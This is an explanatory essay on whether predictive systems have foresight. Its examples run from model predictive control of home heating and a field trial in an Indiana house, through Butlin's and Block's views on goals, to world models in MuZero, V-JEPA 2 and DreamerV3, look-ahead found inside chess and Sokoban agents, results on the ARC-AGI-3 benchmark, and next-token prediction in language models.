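*c*(*p*(0), *u*(0)) + *c*(*p*(1), *u*(1)) + … + *c*(*p*(*N* − 1), *u*(*N* − 1))

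subject to

*p*(0) = *x*(*t*)

*p*(*k* + 1) = *f*(*p*(*k*), *u*(*k*), *d*(*k*))

0 ≤ *u*(*k*) ≤ *u*ₘₐₓ

*L*(*k*) ≤ *p*(*k*) ≤ *U*(*k*)

The function *f* is the model. The temperature limits *L* and *U* can vary over the day to allow a cooler house at night. Only *u*(0) is sent to the heater.

Suppose a room is at 18 °C at five in the morning and must be at 20 °C by eight. The heater is on or off for each whole hour and adds one degree per hour when on. The controller assigns a penalty of 1 for each hour of heating, plus 0.1 for every degree above 18 °C at the start of each hour. The second penalty roughly accounts for the extra heat that a warm room loses, although the room in this example loses none. Of the eight possible on-off sequences, four reach 20 °C in time.

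| 5:00 to 6:00 | 6:00 to 7:00 | 7:00 to 8:00 | Predicted at 8:00 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | On | 21 °C | 3.3 |
| On | On | Off | 20 °C | 2.3 |
| On | Off | On | 20 °C | 2.2 |
| Off | On | On | 20 °C | 2.1 |

Waiting is cheapest, so the controller leaves the heater off at five. At six it repeats the calculation and switches the heater on, and the room reaches 20 °C at eight. An ordinary thermostat whose setting changes to 20 °C at eight would start heating only then, and the room would reach that temperature two hours late.

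The forecasting thermostat would also start at six. But if electricity cost twice as much between seven and eight, heating from six to eight would cost 3.1 and heating from five to seven only 2.3. The predictive controller would therefore start at five, but the forecasting thermostat would still start at six because its single multiplication doesn't include prices.

Measuring again at every step also gives the controller feedback. If someone opens a window and the room is only 18.5 °C at seven, no plan can reach 20 °C by eight. Shi and Jones (2026), in *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings*, describe the usual remedy of letting the plan break a temperature limit, with a penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall. The controller then heats for the whole hour and gets the room to 19.5 °C. Shi and Jones also let the householder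 set a budget for discomfort. Their controller loosens the temperature limits when past discomfort has been under budget and tightens them when it has been over.

### A month in an Indiana house

Chemical plants and oil refineries have used model predictive control since the 1980s, and engineers have since applied it to buildings, vehicles and satellites. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested it in an occupied 1920s house, alongside a controller that used reinforcement learning to keep adjusting its model and objective function. Each controller ran for about a month, planned 24 hours ahead in one-hour steps, and received weather forecasts from an outside service. The occupants wanted 18 °C from midnight to 6 a.m. and 20 °C for the rest of the day.

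The predictive controller's model of the house was a single equation:

*C* × (rate of change of *T*) = (*T*ₘ − *T*)/*R*ₘ + (*T*ₒ − *T*)/*R*ₒ + heating + other gains

Here *T* is the indoor air temperature, *T*ₒ the outdoor temperature, and *T*ₘ the temperature of the heavy parts of the building. *C* is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree, and *R*ₘ and *R*ₒ measure how strongly the building resists heat flow. The researchers fitted these values to about a month of data from the house. According to the fitted model, when it is 0 °C outside, the house needs about 6.4 kW of heat to stay at 18 °C, and another 6.5 kW to warm by one degree an hour.

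After adjusting for outdoor temperature, Mulayim and colleagues found that the predictive controller used 18.1% less heat-pump energy than ordinary control (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%). The learning controller saved 20.9%, which was not significantly different. Some of the savings came from keeping the house cooler. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under ordinary control, 19.1 °C under the predictive controller and 18.3 °C under the learning controller, and the occupants reported discomfort three times with the learning controller. When Mulayim and colleagues also adjusted for indoor temperature, the savings fell to 11.3% for the predictive controller and 8.0% for the learning controller. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) cites a larger saving of 26% to 49%, for heating and cooling together, from another trial in a home.

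The engineers penalized discomfort much less at night than by day, because a high penalty for straying from 18 °C would have stopped the controller from warming the house in advance, before six. Even so, on one mild day the house was below the desired temperature in the early morning, partly because it was getting colder outside.

### Does the heating system have foresight?

The argument that it does is short:

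1. A system has foresight if it contains a predictive model and its present behaviour depends on what that model predicts about later times.
2. A heating system with a model predictive controller contains such a model, and what it does now depends on the temperatures the model predicts.
3. The heating system therefore has foresight.

The second premise is hard to deny. The controller passes the alteration test just as the forecasting thermostat does, because a slower heating rate in its model would make it start heating earlier. In the Indiana house, the heat pump accepted only temperature settings, so each controller sent it the temperature it had predicted for the next hour, rounded to the nearest half degree. The weather forecasts came from outside the system, but the model that used them to predict indoor temperatures was part of it.

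Anyone who rejects the conclusion must therefore change the first premise. The alternative is to accept that the heating system has foresight and treat foresight as a modest ability. This is less strange than it sounds. A pocket calculator does arithmetic, but nobody concludes that it is a mathematician. Likewise, a forecasting thermostat can have foresight and still lack many abilities of a person who lights a fire for guests, such as wondering whether they will be late.

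The criterion could also require the system to have learned its model. The philosopher Fred Dretske made learning a requirement for agency, the ability to act and not merely to behave. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, recounts Daniel Dennett's objection that it is unclear why evolution or design could not serve as well as learning. The simplest reply is that thermostats would then be agents, as would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying, although he grants Dretske the requirement. He adds that an agent should have some independence from what its designers knew.

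Requiring learning for foresight would not exclude the Indiana house, because both controllers used models fitted to data. Learning also doesn't guarantee a sensible model, since the learning controller came to treat sunshine as if it cooled the house. The requirement also gives the wrong answer when an engineer copies a fitted model into a new controller for an identical house next door. The new controller has learned nothing, yet makes the same forecasts and uses them in the same way. Butlin accepts a similar consequence for agency, holding that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. It is harder to deny that the replica has foresight if it looks at the clouds, expects rain and picks up an umbrella.

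Breadth, another possible condition, is a good measure of how much foresight a system has, but it gives no obvious place to draw a line between having some and having none. The heating controller can forecast only indoor temperatures, whereas a broader controller might forecast the temperatures, pressures and flows of an entire refinery. Excluding the heating controller for its narrowness could also exclude a chess program that searches several moves ahead, because that program models only chess. It would be odd to say that such a program does not look ahead.

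### Whose goal is it?

The most appealing extra condition is that the goal must be the system's own. One might say the controller fails this condition because the householder chose the 20 °C target and an engineer chose the objective function.

If a goal is a system's own only when nobody else supplied it, the condition excludes too much. A travel agent who books a later train because the client would miss the earlier one is using foresight, even though the client chose the destination. The agent's personal goals, such as earning a living, don't change this. They explain why the agent took the job, but the forecast about the train would be the same if the agent were working for nothing. People also have goals that come from preferences they did not choose, such as a dislike of being cold.

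Perhaps a system owns its goals if it can change them, as both Indiana controllers could to some extent. Every 12 hours the predictive controller reset the weight it gave discomfort, looking for the lowest value that would keep the predicted share of dissatisfied people under 10%. The learning controller gave temperature almost no weight at first, then increased that weight sharply on its first day, when the house became quite cold. But both controllers' changes served a standard that the engineers had fixed. A person who takes up running to stay healthy also changes one goal to serve another, so serving a further goal is not enough to show that a system's goals belong to someone else.

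Butlin proposes that a system has a goal if it produces its outputs because a process that includes learning has selected them for what they lead to over a series of interactions with its surroundings. An image classifier learns but has no goal, because its training only rewards the right label for each picture and its labels do not affect which picture comes next. A heart has a function but no goal. Programs that learn to win video games do have goals, even though a programmer decided what counts as winning.

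By this standard, the learning controller in Indiana probably had goals of its own. The predictive controller is a borderline case, because engineers fitted its model before installing it, and Butlin denies agency to planners that only receive a model from a programmer. Yet both controllers heated the same house, using similar models and achieving similar savings. A strict version of the ownership condition therefore excludes the travel agent, while Butlin's version includes at least one heating system. Some followers of Rosen would instead require that a system produce and maintain itself, but that condition concerns what the system has at stake, not whether it looks ahead.

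Ownership of goals is better treated as a condition for purpose than as part of the definition of foresight. A system can have foresight without goals of its own, because a prediction does not favour any outcome. The same frost forecast can serve a householder who wants a warm bedroom and a wine merchant who wants a cold cellar. In the optimisation, the model *f* predicts the result of each action, and the cost *c* ranks the results. Replacing *c* with a cost that favours a cold room would make the controller cool the room instead of heating it, but *f* would still make the same predictions about what the heater does.

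The weather model also lacks foresight under the criterion, because it does not act on its forecast. Acting on a forecast requires a way to rank the results, but anyone can supply the ranking. The heating system has foresight that serves the householder's purpose, and it does not have to want a warm room to have that foresight.

### A controller with the answers stored

Solving an optimisation takes time, and a car or a spacecraft may need a new command before the computer has finished. In *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems*, Bemporad, Morari and colleagues (2002) showed how to do the work beforehand. When the model is linear and the objective is quadratic, the possible states divide into regions, and within each region the best action is a linear function of the present state. The function is continuous across the regions.

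Take the room at seven o'clock, one hour before it must be warm, and suppose the heater can now run at any power up to one degree an hour. If the controller should use no more heat than necessary, its best action depends on the temperature *T* as follows:

| Temperature at 7:00 | Best heating, in degrees per hour |
|---|---|
| Below 19 °C | 1 |
| 19 °C to 20 °C | 20 − *T* |
| Above 20 °C | 0 |

The formulas agree where the regions meet, so the heating never jumps. When the simpler on-off heater is used and temperatures are in whole degrees, the stored solution is three rules: heat at five o'clock if the room is at 17 °C or below, at six if it is at 18 °C or below, and at seven if it is at 19 °C or below.

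An explicit controller measures the state, finds the region it falls in and applies that region's formula. Bemporad (2000), in *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, notes that this keeps all the stability and performance of the original. *Model Predictive Control for setpoint tracking* (2024) recommends the approach for the car and aerospace industries, and *Lattice piecewise affine approximation of explicit model predictive control* (2024) applies it to orienting a satellite. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of quantities in the model, so the method suits small systems better than large ones such as refineries.

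The explicit controller starts the heater at six, as the original does. But like someone following the card of starting times, it never calculates what the temperature will be at eight, so it fails the foresight criterion.

The philosopher Ned Block described a similar machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its programmers list every sensible conversation that people could type in an hour. The machine finds the conversations on the list that begin like the one it is having, picks one, and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but Block held that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun. He held that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people designed it, just as children have their own although their parents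 did much to produce it.

By the same reasoning, the original predictive controller has its own foresight, because it works out this morning's plan from this morning's temperature. It is less clear who has the foresight in the case of the explicit controller. The engineers supplied a model and a cost function but, unlike Block's programmers, did not think of each answer. A computer worked out the answers in advance for every temperature the room might have.

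Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which also gives intelligent replies that are not its own. The person at the other end of the radio hears each question, whereas the machine's programmers never see what the questioner types. Likewise, the engineers who designed the controller never learn that the room is at 18 °C this morning. They made a general forecast about any room at 18 °C with two hours to go. That part of the foresight moved to the design stage, but neither the engineers nor the controller ever makes a forecast about this particular morning.

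A critic could object that a difference with no effect on behaviour should not matter. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues against Block that his machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. The heating controllers also behave differently after a change that the table does not cover, such as a new electricity price. Someone then has to rewrite the table, as they would the card. But the controllers differ because the explicit one no longer has a model to plan with. Even on mornings when nothing unusual happens, only the original controller is forecasting.

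A system that stops forecasting and follows a fixed policy may lose its foresight but keep its goals. Butlin holds that a system which learned by reinforcement remains an agent after its engineers stop its learning and fix its policy, because its history still explains what it does. He does not count a network trained merely to copy that policy as an agent, however exact the copy. If he is right, a fixed policy can have goals of its own without forecasting, and the heating controller's forecasts are not enough to give it goals of its own. The fixed policies that AI developers train inside a learned world model, and then run without it, may have goals without forecasting.

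## World models in trained agents

For the house in Indiana, engineers wrote an equation and used data only to fill in a few values. Writing such an equation for a video game or a robot's view of a kitchen is rarely practical, so AI developers train a neural network to predict what will happen next. An agent can use this learned world model to plan each action, or to train a policy that later acts without the model.

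### Learning a model and using it

Suppose a robot pushes a toy car across a floor. Its model assumes that the car rolls *w* centimetres for each unit of force, and *w* starts at 0. The robot pushes with 2 units and the car rolls 6 cm, which is 6 cm further than predicted. A simple training rule corrects *w* after each push:

new *w* = *w* + 0.1 × (distance rolled − distance predicted) × force

If the robot keeps pushing with 2 units, *w* rises to 1.2, then 1.92, then 2.35, and approaches the true value of 3. World models in AI learn in much the same way, but they have millions of adjustable weights and often predict images or summaries of images.

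Now the car has to stop 6 cm away. With decision-time planning, the robot uses its model to predict the result of several possible pushes. The model predicts 3 cm for a push of 1 unit, 6 cm for 2 and 9 cm for 3, so the robot uses 2. Alternatively, the robot can practise inside the model beforehand, trying pushes for many target distances until it learns to divide the distance by 3. When it later pushes the real car, it does the division without calculating where the car will stop.

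Both methods give the same push until someone lays a carpet on which the car rolls only 2 cm per unit. After the robot corrects *w* to 2, planning gives a push of 3 units and the car rolls 6 cm. The practised rule still gives 2 units, and the car stops at 4 cm. The rule improves only after the robot practises again in the corrected model.

### Planning at the moment of action

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), plans at decision time. It turns the current board or screen, *o*, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and then imagines a series of actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

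*s*₀ = *h*(*o*)

(*r*ₖ, *s*ₖ) = *g*(*s*ₖ₋₁, *a*ₖ)

(*p*ₖ, *v*ₖ) = *f*(*s*ₖ)

For each imagined step, MuZero's model predicts the immediate reward, the total reward to expect from then on, and the most promising next moves. If one move earns 1 point and leads to a position worth 2 more, and another earns nothing but leads to a position worth 5, MuZero rates the second higher. It compares many sequences of moves using Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores promising sequences but occasionally tries neglected ones. It searches again after each real move.

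V-JEPA 2 is a model from Meta that plans for robots. Its developers first trained it on more than a million hours of video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict numerical summaries of the missing parts, called features, rather than their pixels. This is closer to filling gaps than to forecasting, but the network also became good at anticipating what people in kitchen videos would do next. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports a record score of 39.7 on a test of this ability, which roughly means that the right action was among the network's five best guesses 40% of the time. At this stage the network fails the foresight criterion because, like a weather model, it does not act on its predictions.

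The developers then used less than 62 hours of robot video to train a version called V-JEPA 2-AC, which predicts how the features will change if the robot's arm moves in a certain way. A user gives it a picture of the desired result. If *z*₍goal₎ stands for the features of that picture and *ẑ*(*N*) for the predicted features after *N* movements, the robot looks for the movements that minimise

|*ẑ*(*N*) − *z*₍goal₎|

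The system makes the first movement of its plan, looks again and makes a new plan, as a model predictive controller does. Robot arms in two laboratories picked up and placed objects with this method. *World Models* (2026), a survey, notes that the system had no training on these particular tasks and never received a reward.

MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC both meet the criterion when they act, because changing what their models predict would change what they do. During training, MuZero uses the results of its searches to improve its suggestions *p*, so its forecasts also shape what it learns. V-JEPA 2-AC learns from recordings, and its forecasts don't affect any behaviour until it controls a robot arm.

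### Practising in imagination

DreamerV3 learns a world model too, but uses it only for practice. Its developers described it in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) and published it in *Nature* in 2025. Among other things, it learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) sets out its main parts as equations, which in simplified form are

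*h*(*t*) = *f*(*h*(*t* − 1), *z*(*t* − 1), *a*(*t* − 1))

*z*(*t*) = *q*(*h*(*t*), *x*(*t*))

*ẑ*(*t*) = *p*(*h*(*t*))

Here *h* is a running memory, *a* is the action and *x* is the image on the screen. The features *z* depend on the image, while *ẑ* is the model's prediction of those features before it receives the image. In the full system, both are partly random. Other networks predict the reward, whether the game will continue, and the image.

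To train its policy, DreamerV3 starts from a recorded situation and uses *ẑ* instead of *z*, so it no longer needs images. The policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next features and the reward, and the policy chooses again. Another network, the critic, learns to estimate the total reward that will follow. The policy is then adjusted to choose actions that lead to more predicted reward.

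When playing the real game, DreamerV3 updates *h*, computes *z* from the screen image, and passes both to the policy, which picks an action. It does not run rollouts or use *ẑ*. Deleting the parts that predict features, images and rewards from a trained agent would not change how it plays.

DreamerV3 computes the memory *h* partly from the last action, before it processes the new image. This resembles how the brain uses copies of motor commands to estimate where the hand is now. But the estimate is only of the present, so a trained DreamerV3 agent does not meet the foresight criterion when it acts.

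DreamerV3 comes much closer to meeting Rosen's definition during training. The definition requires a system to change state in accord with a model's predictions, and revising a policy because of predicted rewards is such a change. An agent that practised in a different model would have learned to act differently. However, each rollout starts from a past situation and predicts what could have followed from it, not what is about to happen in the current game. Similarly, when a tennis player mentally rehearses returns the night before a match and then plays by reflex, the rehearsal involves foresight but the individual strokes need not. DreamerV3 did its own rehearsing, unlike the heating controller with stored answers.

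| | MuZero | V-JEPA 2-AC | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model predicts | Reward, value, promising moves | Features of later camera images | Features, images, reward, whether the game continues |
| Forecasts shape behaviour through training | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rollouts when acting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of altering the forecasts after training | Different moves | Different movements | None |

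An agent that stops forecasting when it acts does not necessarily perform worse. *Dream to Control* (2019) compared the first version of Dreamer, which practises on predicted rollouts during training, with alternatives that included PlaNet, which plans at decision time. Dreamer did better than the alternatives on 16 of 20 control tasks and equalled them on the other four. The comparison does not isolate the effect of practising instead of planning, because Dreamer's critic also estimated rewards beyond the end of each rollout. Even so, the results suggest that the foresight criterion does not measure skill.

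### Do the predictions concern anything that matters?

A sceptic might say that these systems predict images rather than consequences. A person who sees a vase fall foresees its loss, while an image-prediction network predicts only a new arrangement of colours.

This does not apply to MuZero, whose model predicts rewards and values and never has to reproduce the board. It also misdescribes DreamerV3. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that reconstructing the image forces all the information in it to pass through the model's internal state. The policy is trained on those internal states, as *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) points out, to maximise predicted reward. Reconstruction is therefore a way of training the model. It helped on most tasks in *Dream to Control*, but *MuDreamer* presents a version of Dreamer that learns without it.

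The objection has more force against V-JEPA 2-AC. *World Models* describes its family of networks as learning which aspects of the future are predictable and relevant, but training on video tests only whether they are predictable. The goal picture has to contain everything that matters about a task. If a cup with a hairline crack has almost the same features as an intact one, nothing leads the robot to handle the cracked cup gently.

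A model that predicts only what matters for its current goal is less useful when the goal changes. MuZero's hidden state for Go needs to contain only what helps predict good moves and the winner. If someone wanted it to arrange the stones in a pattern instead, the model might have discarded the information it needed, much as a rat that has stored only how rewarding each action was cannot respond when one food becomes unpleasant. V-JEPA 2-AC, by contrast, can pursue a new goal as soon as someone gives it a photograph of that goal. Requiring a forecast to be about something the agent values would therefore be a mistake.

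### Look-ahead inside a chess network

MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC have explicit planning procedures, so it is easy to see where they forecast. A network without such a procedure might still have learned to look ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) investigates this in Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a tree search. The paper studies the network without the search. The network processes a position once and gives a probability for every legal move, yet its rating on the chess site Lichess is above 2600.

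The developers had trained this network on the results of searches by an earlier version. It could have learned habits from those results, such as attacking two pieces at once with a knight whenever the position looks a certain way. To find cases where such habits would not be enough, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network did not.

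In one of these, White gives up a knight, a black pawn takes it, and a white rook then delivers checkmate on the square h4. If the network looks ahead, it must work out the rook's move before recommending the knight's. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the position that altered the network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran the network on the original position but replaced its internal numbers for one square with those from the changed position.

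The square where the third move would land, such as h4, was unusually important. Replacing its numbers in the tenth of the network's 15 layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the square where the first move lands, replacing the numbers of the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

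Jenner and colleagues also interfered with the network's attention heads, components that pass information between squares. One head often carried information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting this one connection out of about 1.5 million to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of one type of piece. When the third move was a rook's, for example, the researchers stopped the rook heads from passing on what the rook could do from its new square. Blocking the relevant heads had an effect of at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tried.

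Finally, they trained a probe, a small program that reads information from a network's internal numbers. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

The probe by itself would be weak evidence of foresight. If a commuter turns left at the church every morning, an observer can predict the turn several streets earlier, whether or not the commuter is thinking about it. The experiments on the attention heads are more convincing because they show that the network computes what a rook would do on a square it has not reached, and that its choice of first move depends on the result.

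However, the puzzles were unusual in that the first two moves landed on the same square in 83% of them, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position.

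A network may not act on its own forecast. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the experiments on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the network finds the right move partway through its calculation and then abandons it. The paper attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. The same network therefore meets the foresight criterion on some moves, as when it solves the knight sacrifice, but not on moves that a preference determines regardless of the forecast.

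If Butlin is right that a network trained only to copy another system's choices is not an agent, this network also looks ahead without having goals of its own.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had no planner to copy, unlike the chess network, which learned from a system that searched. "Model-free" means its designers gave it no separate world model, so it learned only by acting and receiving rewards.

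The agent played Sokoban, in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck forever. The agent's network had three layers, repeated its calculation three times before each move, and kept 32 numbers for every square in each layer.

Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe had only 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle itself, and similar probes given only the board did much worse. Drawn as arrows, the answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and in some puzzles the agent first formed a short route, then replaced it with a longer one when the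 first was blocked.

To test whether the agent used these arrows, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to its target. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to the squares on that route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table compares the results with those from adding random patterns of similar size.

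| Layer altered | Agent goes the long way | With random patterns | Box goes the long way | With random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The researchers changed the arrows to mark only the beginning of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. Changing the arrows changed the agent's route, so they were not a by-product of habit. The change affected more than one move, so the arrows recorded more than the agent's next move.

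The agent also benefited from time to think. When Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five moves of a game, the arrows became better predictions of what it later did. The board had not changed, so an agent relying on stored responses to the board would not have benefited from waiting. During training, the agent began to solve extra levels when given this time only as the arrows became accurate.

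One could still argue that the arrows are intentions rather than forecasts, since an agent can intend to turn left without predicting what lies around the corner. The arrows for boxes describe effects on the world, but a box in Sokoban goes wherever the agent pushes it, so an intended push is hard to distinguish from a predicted movement. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans by their consequences comes mainly from individual examples. A better test would change what the agent expects a push to do without changing which pushes it intends to make.

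Even so, this is stronger evidence that an agent uses a model than the theorem on general agents can provide. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but it is unknown whether such agents learn to plan in less grid-like environments.

### Unfamiliar games

Researchers cannot yet trace plans through the largest AI systems as they did in Sokoban, so they rely more on behaviour. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of simple games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and rules, and plan. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, keeps some games hidden so that developers cannot train their systems on them.

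The best model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out in March 2026 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). It used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

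In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the adapted setup raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had found a similar effect with GPT-5.6. The weights were the same in both setups, so much of any information the model has about a new game must be in the record it builds while playing.

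A player could win by trial and error, but that takes many moves. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This makes blind trial and error very unlikely. It does not rule out well-chosen habits, such as assuming that a key opens a door or that a moving figure is an enemy, which could help a player make a lot of progress without any forecast.

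The notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote are more informative. In one game it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, the coordinates of the controls that changed them, and an ordered list of changes still to make. In a separate trial, where it could also write and run programs, it wrote one to find routes through a maze with guards, another to model the guards' patrols, and a third to check its predictions against what happened. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was building its own simulator, whereas the agents of January had made poor use of a ready-made one.

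In that trial, the agent and its programs together clearly contained a predictive model. An investigator could easily test whether the agent relied on it by secretly changing the patrol program to place a guard one square too far to the left. An agent that relied on the forecast would then walk into the real guard. The investigator could test the notes in the same way, for example by changing the recorded length of a mechanism. This test would be much harder to run on the hidden reasoning that the adapted setup preserves.

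The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, accepts that GPT-6 Astra builds them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that the key question is how robust this ability is, and regretted that outsiders know so little about how the system works. ARC Prize points out that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A model that predicts a patrolling guard perfectly after watching one circuit may do much worse with a person, who can notice the agent and change course.

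## Whether predicting the next token is anticipation

GPT-6 Astra's notes and programs contained forecasts about guards and mechanisms, but the model wrote them by predicting one token at a time. Some people conclude that a language model must anticipate, since all it does is predict, and others that it cannot, since it only works out the next small piece of text. The two sides often mean different things by "prediction".

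### Three things called prediction

Given the words "She took her umbrella because it looked like", a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 80% to "rain", 5% to "snow" and tiny amounts to thousands of others. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this step can produce a sentence or a book.

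"Prediction" can mean the task that developers set during training. They take existing text and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error is

loss = −log *p*(actual next token)

averaged over many tokens. The loss for "rain" is 0.22 if the model gave it 80%, and 3.0 if the model gave it 5%.

"Prediction" can also mean the model's output, a list of probabilities for the next token. When the model reads someone else's text, this list is a forecast in the ordinary sense and can be checked against the token that comes next. When the model writes, the list works as a policy, because the program draws the next token from it. Drawing from the list is not enough to count as acting on a forecast, since a lottery machine filled mostly with red balls also draws according to probabilities without forecasting the result.

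Finally, a language model may contain an inner forecast of text further ahead, such as the last word of a line it has not begun. Neither the training task nor the output guarantees this, since patterns learned from past text might produce the same probabilities without one. The model meets the foresight criterion only if what it writes now depends on an inner forecast.

A sceptic can argue that it never does:

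1. A language model forecasts text, not the results of its own acts.
2. It forecasts only one token ahead.
3. It chooses nothing in the light of its forecast.
4. Predicting the next token is therefore not foresight.

The premise about acts is true during initial training, because the text is already written and the model's output can't affect what follows. It is false when the model generates text, because each token it writes becomes part of its later input, and a bad opening limits what can sensibly follow. Text can also record the results of acts. When an agent types a command, software adds the command's output to the text. A model trained on many such records can assign probabilities to that output before the command runs, and predicting the text is then the same as predicting the result.

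### Looking past the next token

A model that outputs only the next token may still have to take later words into account, so the premise about a one-token horizon is mistaken. Suppose "Someone who handles financial records is" will continue with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "a bookkeeper" 30% and "an auditor" 10%. The right probability for "an" is then 60% + 10% = 70%. A perfect next-token predictor must therefore give probabilities that reflect later words, although it could do so just by having learned that "an" often follows talk of financial records.

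*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) examines how five Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an". It uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity down into features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is". Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", strengthening them fivefold made "an" more likely. Both effects were much weaker when the researchers froze all the other features, so the features for the noun work partly through others that select the article. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion weights, wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

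This is an inner forecast that affects the current word, though it reaches only two tokens ahead. Training can encourage a network to prepare for much later tokens, because its calculations at each token remain available when it processes the ones that follow. Training reduces the total error over a passage, so it can strengthen a calculation at the fifth token because the result helps at the twelfth.

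Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked whether models prepare in this way. They distinguished "pre-caching", in which a model computes something that is useful only later, from "breadcrumbs", in which whatever helps with the present token happens to help later too.

To separate the two, Wu and his co-authors trained "myopic" networks. These could still use their earlier calculations, but training did not adjust those calculations in response to errors on later tokens. The researchers first tried an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each step, a small network received a random number, *x*. Usually it only had to repeat the number, but with probability *p* it had to add up sin(10*x*) for the previous ten numbers instead. The sum is easy if the network calculates each sine when its number arrives, but calculating all ten at once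 is hard for such a small network.

With *p* at 0.3, ordinary training gave an error of 0.003 and myopic training 1.03, hardly better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. Probing showed that the ordinarily trained network computed each sine immediately, even with *p* at 0.01, when any given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed. But none of its calculations estimate whether a sum is coming, so it prepares without forecasting. Pre-caching by itself is therefore only implicit anticipation, like that of the bacteria that make maltose enzymes when they meet lactose.

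The effect was much smaller in ordinary language. The table gives results for networks with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights. The last column converts each loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the same uncertainty.

| Training | Loss | Equivalent number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 | 27 |
| Myopic | 3.40 | 30 |
| No access to earlier calculations | 5.33 | 206 |

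Most of the benefit of earlier calculations therefore comes from breadcrumbs. However, the advantage of ordinary training grew with model size, and Wu and colleagues no longer considered it negligible at 2.8 billion weights. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation in another model, Gemma 2. The features that training had shaped most for later use contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than immediately useful features did.

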